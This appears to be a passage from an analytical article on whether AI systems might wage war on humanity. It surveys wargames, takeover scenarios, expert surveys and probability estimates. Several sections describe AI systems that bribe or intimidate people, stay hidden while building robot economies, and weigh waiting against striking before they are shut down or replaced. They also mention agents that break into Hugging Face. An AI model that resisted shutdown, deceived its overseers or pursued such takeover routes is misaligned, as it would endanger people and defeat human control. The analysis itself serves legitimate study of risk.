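Some players proposed building physical off switches into machines, because the agents might disable a software switch. In two sessions, players worried about security and civil rights, since whoever controlled the switches could also shut down machines for bad reasons. Others wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one session, the players realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks that any response would depend on.

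The players also wanted to strike back. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area and would damage equipment that people needed. Some thought civilians should perhaps destroy dangerous machines, but others feared that vigilantes would wreck systems essential for recovery. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

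That pessimism is weak evidence about who would win. The researchers wrote the scenario in advance, so no one played the AI agents and the players' first decisions could not stop the agents from spreading. The scenario also assumed that agents could spread worldwide and run factories, which was the hardest step. Analysts from RAND and other organisations made up 33 of the 50 players, and 11 of the 12 in one session. The researchers also changed the scenario slightly between sessions.

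The exercise is better evidence about preparation. Former deputy secretaries and serving officials could not name a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, and such a plan would also help against human attackers. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* identifies similar gaps outside the exercise. Governments have no common framework for these incidents, do not agree on the best warning signs, and depend heavily on tests that AI developers run themselves.

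### Ord's argument that an AI needs no robots

An AI system might avoid many of these problems by having people do the physical work. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that an AI system could take control using only words, pictures and sounds, and that films have misled people into thinking it would need robots. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan conquered by persuading or frightening millions of others into fighting for them. An AI system might do the same, or pay people who did not know whom they were working for.

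The objection is that those rulers also had police, armies and supporters who expected to gain from their success. An AI system would have to build that support while many people were looking for signs of such a plot. It could hide a small operation more easily than a large one. If each helper had a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering the truth and reporting it in a given month, the chance of exposure that month would be about 1 per cent with ten helpers and 63 per cent with 1,000. Exposure might not end the plot, since some people would probably go on helping for money, out of fear or because they preferred the AI system to their government.

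Ord's argument shows that a lack of capable robots does not guarantee safety. It also implies that a takeover is less likely to take the form of a war between machines and humans. If people did the fighting on both sides, the conflict would look like an ordinary civil war or coup, even though an AI system devised one side's strategy.

### Reasons to avoid a war, or to wait

A capable AI system seeking more power would have good reasons not to start an open war. Fighting would reveal its intentions, unite people who might otherwise disagree, and damage the power stations and chip factories it needed. It could probably gain more by being useful, since people would build its data centres and robots for it. If it did attack them, it would do better to wait until it no longer needed their labour.

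*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a version of this. The paper sets out ways AI might lead to the death of nearly everyone, as possibilities to prevent rather than predictions. In one story, an AI system that runs a social media service worries about people shutting it down. It bribes and intimidates an employee of another company into copying a more capable AI, and the two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few per cent of people, but less than half, side with the systems and win a global war with their help. The systems then keep the survivors comfortable while secretly building a robot economy that can run without people, and kill the survivors once it is built.

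The story is inconsistent about how patient the AI systems are. They wait before killing the survivors but announce themselves at the beginning, when people can still fight back. A more careful system would have stayed hidden and avoided the war.

Waiting is also risky, because people might switch the system off or replace it. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of winning now and a 90 per cent chance in 20 years. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that people remove it, its chance of lasting 20 years and then winning is about 60 per cent, so waiting gives it better odds. If the yearly chance of removal is 20 per cent, that figure falls to about 1 per cent, and it would do better to fight at once. AI companies currently replace their models much more often than every 20 years. A system might therefore act early despite poor odds, unless it expected its successors to share its goals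 or preferred to bargain.

An AI system might also misjudge its chances and start a conflict it had no prospect of winning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not plan patiently, and their intrusion was discovered within days.

If an AI system waited until it was overwhelmingly strong, the result might not count as a war. Singer and Small's definition requires both sides to be able to fight, and people who had handed over their weapons, factories and power stations might not be able to. Critch and Tsimerman also describe a future in which nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots gain legal rights, outvote people and become the main customers for most goods. Landowners then find that covering fields with solar panels pays better than growing food, and most people starve. Machines easily crush the few violent protests. For this to happen, governments would have to give robots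 the vote and then allow a famine, over years in which people could see what was happening. It therefore seems much less plausible than a gradual loss of influence without mass starvation.

### Automated escalation between states

A war could also begin without any AI system seeking power. In a "flash war", the automated forces of two states respond to each other faster than people can stop them. Critch and Tsimerman describe how this might grow into a catastrophe. In their scenario, robots take over mining, factory work and farming, so countries trade less and have less to lose by fighting. Each country guards its borders with millions of AI-controlled drones. To look tough in negotiations, leaders program the drones to attack automatically if an enemy crosses certain lines. One crossing triggers a counterattack that goes too far and crosses another line. Leaders do not want to look weak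 by calling a halt, so the machines keep fighting even as the people who sent them die.

The size of each response strongly affects whether an accident escalates. Suppose one drone crosses a border by accident and each side's rule is to send twice as many as it has just faced. The tenth response would involve 1,024 drones, and if each response took 30 seconds, the exchange would last five minutes. If each side sent only half as many as it faced, even an accident involving 100 drones would die out after six or seven responses. But the two sides may measure responses differently, so that each believes its own are smaller.

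Some early experiments suggest that AI might make this worse. *AI as Strategist* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents played strategists, trading dozens of moves a day in search of an advantage. Even models aware of the danger of escalation could be drawn into spirals that led towards conflict. These were simulations, and governments might give real systems more cautious instructions. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre discusses a broader worry that AI could change tactics until people cannot keep up with the fighting. He calls this a "singularity" in warfare, but urges humility about predicting it because the technology is so new.

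The main objection to Critch and Tsimerman's story is that governments have strong reasons to build in a way to stop the fighting. They can limit how many weapons a system may use without approval, require a pause after each exchange of fire, and set up direct lines to the other side. Ammunition would also run out, and replacing it would take far longer than using it. The story could happen only if leaders rejected or removed every such limit and countries made their own chips and magnets, which none can fully do today.

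These safeguards make a short, destructive clash more plausible than a war that kills almost everyone. Such a clash would still be a war between states unless the forces ignored an order to halt and began to pursue their own goals.

### Robot companies against states

Critch and Tsimerman also imagine a conflict between governments and the companies that own robots. In their story, private fleets are mining materials and building more robots without outside help by 2029. Governments feel threatened but cannot agree on laws. Employees begin to trust their company more than the state to protect them, and those who disagree resign, which leaves a more hostile workforce.

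Fighting starts when a foreign government's spy drones approach one company's buildings. The company destroys them and attacks drone bases abroad without permission. Its own government sends in the police, and the company responds with a secret cyberattack. The government traces the cyberattack to the company and uses military force. Robot companies elsewhere fear the same treatment, so several civil wars begin at once. One company finally releases a disease as a bargaining threat, and most people die.

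The story depends heavily on early self-sufficiency. It has humanoid robots doing almost any human job by 2027, but at the end of 2026 real ones in paid work are mostly carrying bins and loading parts. A real robot company needs electricity, imported components, bank accounts and permission to use its land, and a government could cut off any of these before sending soldiers. Employees who defied the state would also risk prison for their employer.

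A story with many steps is unlikely to happen exactly as told. If this one needs eight things to happen and each has a 70 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has about a 6 per cent chance. A conflict between companies and states is more likely than that, because it could begin in many other ways, but people would give the orders on both sides. The story is more useful as an account of how large robot forces might come to exist outside any government's control, where an AI system could later gain command of them.

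### Whether AI could kill everyone by other means

An AI system might try to kill people without using robots. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer, examines nuclear war, engineered diseases and the use of geoengineering to deliberately overheat the planet. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that pandemics and nuclear war seem more tangible to him than AI doom, but that his team tried to take the possibility of extinction seriously.

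The researchers found that human extinction would be very hard to cause, mainly because people are numerous and live in many places. They concluded that a single nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, would probably leave survivors. But they saw a serious risk that an AI system might start a nuclear war, either by deceiving someone with the authority to launch weapons or by gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems.

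They thought human attackers might one day be able to use a new disease, but that an AI system would need widespread, generally capable robots to do the physical work itself. Extinction is also a demanding standard, because a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. Changing the climate enough to kill everyone would take enormous industrial activity over a long time, and people would have many chances to notice and stop it.

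For any of these methods, the AI system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. No AI system is close to having the last of these. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the conclusion that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could cause great devastation if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

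The Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam non-profit, replied that the study had set the wrong test, because conquerors rarely kill everyone. They kill enough people to convince the rest that resistance is pointless. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The organisation argued that once an AI system had control, it could take as long as it needed to pursue its other goals and could make people do much of the work. It also objected that three methods are a small sample of what a system much cleverer than the researchers might think of.

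The point about control is convincing, but the Dutch example makes conquest look too easy. German troops had already invaded, and the Dutch army had no realistic hope of stopping them. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians, a much larger share of the population than in the Dutch case, but Britain kept fighting because it still had an air force, a navy and the sea around it. People keep fighting when they believe they can still win, and that would depend on whether they still controlled power stations, weapons and food supplies when the AI system made its demands.

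The objection about unknown methods is harder to assess, because nobody can estimate the chance that an AI system would use a method that no one has described. The RAND team's study of three methods cannot rule out a fourth. Its findings on those three give some reassurance about extinction but much less about defeat, because an AI system would not have to kill everyone, or fight for very long, to force a surrender.

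## What experts say about likelihood and timing

Researchers, forecasters and company executives have published many estimates of when AI will match people and how likely it is to end in disaster. The best-known estimates are about events that might lead to a war between machines and people, result from one, or happen without any fighting, but they don't give a probability for the war itself.

| Question that forecasters answer | What it leaves out |
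|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | Weapons, robots and a reason to fight; many definitions require no physical ability |
| When could machines do all human work? | Whether the machines would disobey people |
| Will AI cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment? | How it would happen, and any war that people won |
| When will armies rely mainly on autonomous machines? | Whether the machines would stop taking orders |

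The question about extinction or disempowerment is the closest to a question about war, but the answer sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of war. An AI system could disempower people by persuasion, without fighting, and machines could also fight a war for two years and lose.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran the largest recent survey. Researchers answered this fourth round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in leading conferences and journals in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses.

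One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the previous round. The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

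When the same researchers were asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent who felt that way about a powerful AI with badly set goals. A person can consistently think that a disaster is unlikely but would be terrible, and that deepfakes are a more pressing problem.

Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. This could matter because their views may differ from those of other researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive AI progress than people at the leading companies. Twenty of the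 25 still considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

The result can depend heavily on who answers. When organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience a slightly reworded version of the question before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. People who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most researchers, but the rewording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys may also have affected the result.

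Smaller surveys from late 2026 show similar disagreement. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some said nobody knew enough to give a number.

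Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 researchers in October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. Most thought the main dangers would come from how people use AI and from its effects on society.

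Some surveys use a lower threshold for catastrophe. In research for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent if developers and governments add no more safeguards. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the research defined such harm as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack that bankrupted several banks but killed nobody could qualify.

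The Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks forecasters' accuracy, uses a threshold closer to a large war. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article describes humanity as "probably not" doomed, but the odds as worryingly high. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe on that scale by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave about 2 per cent. For extinction, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.4 per cent. These forecasts predate ChatGPT's success and AI agents that break into companies, so they are now better evidence of how far the two groups disagreed than of the present risk.

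### Dates for mental work and physical work

Forecasts of AGI mostly concern mental work, but machines fighting a war would also need to repair power stations and load weapons. The AI Impacts surveys don't cleanly separate the dates for mental and physical work. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and the newer round share most of their questions, including one about "high-level machine intelligence", which means that machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the latest round.

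Other respondents, asked when machines could do every occupation, gave 2098 as the date for a 50 per cent chance, 56 years later than the date for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the two dates can't both be right. The difference comes at least partly from how people think about the two questions. They may think of recent successes when they imagine separate tasks, but of all the awkward parts of the job when they imagine a plumber or surgeon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap, of more than 69 years, in the 2023 survey.

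Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines predictions from many people, provides a better comparison. It has two long-running questions on general AI. The easier one requires a single system to pass language and mathematics tests, hold a convincing conversation and learn a video game. The harder one also requires broader knowledge, programming skill and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. In July 2026 the forecasts were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. Part of the four-year gap presumably reflects the difficulty of the assembly task, though a robot that can build one model car on a table would still be far from able to replace a power station's maintenance crew.

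The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects even the mental work to take much longer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's regular surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of such AI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

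| Forecast | Milestone | Physical work required | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | Assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI in non-physical occupations | None | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task | All | 2042 |
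| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | All | 2098 |

Roboticists also expect robots to gain manual skill later than the earliest dates forecast for AGI. Holson estimates that useful home robots are at least six years away, and Brooks that dexterous humanoids are more than ten years away. If AI can do mental work before manual work, there will be a period when it can plan a military campaign but still needs people to keep its data centres running. An AI system that wanted power during that period would have little ability to sustain a war and strong reasons to use persuasion, money or hacking instead.

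AI might shorten that period by speeding up robotics research. Suppose general-purpose robots are 20 years away at the present pace, with ten years of thinking and ten of building and testing. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the wait falls to 11 years. To cut it to two years, building and testing would also have to go ten times as fast, which would probably require a lot of factories and robots.

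### The forecasts of November 2026

The prominent forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, imagined AI taking over AI research in 2027 and wiping out humanity by mid-2030. In the scenario, the AI waits until it has a robot economy and then kills people with disease, which is not really a war because they have no chance to fight back.

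The group has since moved its dates both later and earlier. HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reports that by January 2026 the group expected AI to write software autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to arrive in 2034. Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's own date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI agents had improved faster than they expected. The dates in their August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), were only slightly earlier.

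The largest change came after METR published an investigation of Anthropic on 5 November, having spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, test scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI caused about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, which alone would raise progress to roughly 1.7 times its earlier rate.

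Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. They defined this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

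Most of the forecasting methods pointed to 2027. Extrapolating the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its ability to choose promising experiments) gave a date by the end of that year. Extrapolating the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in their own work gave mid-2028. But many of the methods rely on the same recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

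The forecasters' model had also just failed badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent, and Lifland and colleagues could not settle on an explanation. The model had predicted too little progress, which is a reason to take early dates seriously, but also to doubt that a revised version can predict the timing to within a few months.

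METR's investigation has limits too. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had made METR's work harder to check by redacting a lot. He also wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, but the company's measured progress had less than doubled. A large gain in individual productivity may therefore do little for a company's overall progress, especially when people estimate the gain themselves.

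Some later forecasts were more alarming. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had already warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, Christiano suggested that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Lifland was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

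In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected these reactions and thought some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also distinguished between several events that people often treat as one, including AI taking over AI research, the point at which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and everyone's death.

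A visible takeover might involve fighting, but a point of no return could pass without anyone noticing. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz complained that some people use "loss of control" to mean human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. Even if Lifland's warning about 3 to 12 months proved correct, a war would not necessarily happen in that time. The November forecasts are based on software and research, and contain no comparable evidence of a sudden acceleration in robot repair or mining.

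### The people who are most worried

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He argues that people have never created something that may soon be cleverer than they are. The methods he mentions are talking to people, designing viruses and launching cyberattacks, none of which requires a robot army.

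Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, worries most about AI agents, which act as well as answer questions. He told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write. Published in February, it said that AI systems could not yet escape control permanently but were improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was. The intrusion at Hugging Face five months later supports the report's warning about improving abilities, but the agents involved still depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

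People who work at AI companies have given some of the highest figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three of these figures.

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 per cent and gave no date in the interview cited.
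- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These estimates are further apart than they look, because they cover different periods. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent in a decade would be about 1 per cent a year, and 70 per cent in three years would be about 33 per cent a year. Employees' views deserve attention because they can see unreleased models. But they can't infer from what a model can do how governments, armies and power companies would respond to it.

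Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In 2025 he had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, without limiting this to extinction or to AI that escapes control. His call to slow down fits poorly with the claim sceptics sometimes make that such warnings are advertising for powerful products, although a slower race might also suit a company that is ahead.

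### The sceptics

Yann LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lacked abilities even a cat has, including persistent memory, planning and a working understanding of the physical world. He has since left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI, so he now has a commercial interest in others sharing his doubts about language models, although he held those doubts long before he started it.

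His claim about planning is now much less convincing, since AI agents carry out long tasks and 700 of them joined a single attack. His claim about the physical world has held up better, because robots have improved quickly but still often fail at jobs with many steps. This second claim may matter more for a war, since even a machine side that planned very well would soon have to stop fighting if it could not maintain its equipment.

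Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main deep-learning research group, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem was too far off for anyone to work on usefully. Stuart Russell replied that people were already planning the trip to Mars, and should think about what they would breathe when they arrived. Researchers can now test AI systems for behaviour that might lead to an AI takeover, so Ng's claim that useful work was impossible no longer holds, whatever the chance of a takeover.

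Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*, said in January 2026 that AI would need many more practical skills to bring about such a scenario, and that enormous inertia in the real world would delay complete social change. Both comments came before METR's findings, which weaken any argument that AI research is about to slow down. The findings do little to weaken Murray's point about inertia, because permits, construction, training and procurement could each slow a country's arming and automation even if AI research went twice as fast.

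### What military analysts expect

Military forecasts usually concern machines that fight for a government. In July 2024 Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, guessed that robots would make up between a quarter and a third of the American military in 10 to 15 years. Whether he is right may depend on how people count robots, since a cheap single-use drone and a $30 million uncrewed jet are each one machine.

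Scharre gives no date for a "singularity" in warfare, when people can no longer keep up with the fighting, and like Milley he is mainly describing how states might fight one another. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warned that millions or billions of armed drones coordinated by a powerful AI could form an unbeatable army. Such an army is closer to the scale of a war between machines and people, though he was worried mainly about a government or other group using it to seize power. An AI system that gained control of the army would already have most of the weapons it needed for a war against people.

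Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, points out that a superintelligent computer working on military problems would not automatically fit into strategic plans that armed forces have built up over decades. This is a good reason to expect slow adoption in peacetime, but a weaker one in wartime, when armies can change their methods within months, as Ukraine's did with drones.

### How to combine the probabilities

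Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made one of the clearest estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first shared in 2021. He breaks the argument that a catastrophe will happen by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
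|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans strategically and has the advanced skills needed to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive systems that sometimes do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
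| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the summary that raised his total from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises. Even if he had become certain of the first premise, which concerns when capable AI will arrive, the total would have risen only to 7.9 per cent. He must therefore also have become more worried about a later premise or about catastrophes that the six premises miss.

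Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by about 15 per cent of its value, so that 40 per cent becomes 46 per cent and 65 becomes 75, doubles the total to about 10 per cent. Few people can tell whether their confidence in such a claim is really 40 or 46 per cent, so nobody should treat the difference between a 5 and a 10 per cent total as precise.

Carlsmith gave another reason for a higher figure in his essay *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023). People who expect to become much more worried once they see very capable AI should be more worried already. His original numbers implied a 7.9 per cent risk if such AI arrived by 2070. If he expected to raise that figure to 20 per cent on seeing it arrive, and the chance of its arrival was 65 per cent, his present estimate should be at least 13 per cent.

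People often quote estimates like these without their conditions, which makes the risk look too high. Williams's 70 per cent assumes no regulation or slowdown. Someone who accepts that figure but sees an even chance of a slowdown that would cut the risk to 10 per cent should put the overall risk at 40 per cent. Carlsmith's 40 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment likewise applies only if four earlier things have gone wrong.

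The other mistake is to treat linked conditions as independent, which usually makes the combined probability too low. A machine-versus-human war has six requirements: coordination, weapons, production, physical labour, command and hostile goals. If each had a 50 per cent chance of being met by some date, treating them as independent would give a 1.6 per cent chance that all six would be met.

Now suppose the 50 per cent figures come from uncertainty about how fast AI will advance. There is an even chance of fast or slow progress. With fast progress each requirement has a 90 per cent chance, and with slow progress each has a 10 per cent chance. Every requirement still has an overall chance of 50 per cent, but the chance of all six together is:

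(0.5 × 0.9⁶) + (0.5 × 0.1⁶) ≈ 27%

The answer is about 17 times as high, although none of the individual probabilities has changed. The links are probably weaker than this for some requirements. Faster AI progress would help with coordination and factory design, but it would not necessarily give AI systems hostile goals, and it might frighten governments into controlling their weapons more tightly.

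Carlsmith makes each probability depend on the earlier premises, which avoids wrongly treating them as independent, but his total is not the probability of a war. If his 10 per cent estimate is right and a fifth of such catastrophes would involve sustained fighting between machines and people, the chance of a war that permanently disempowers humanity is 2 per cent. A full estimate would add the chance of a war that did not, including one that people won.
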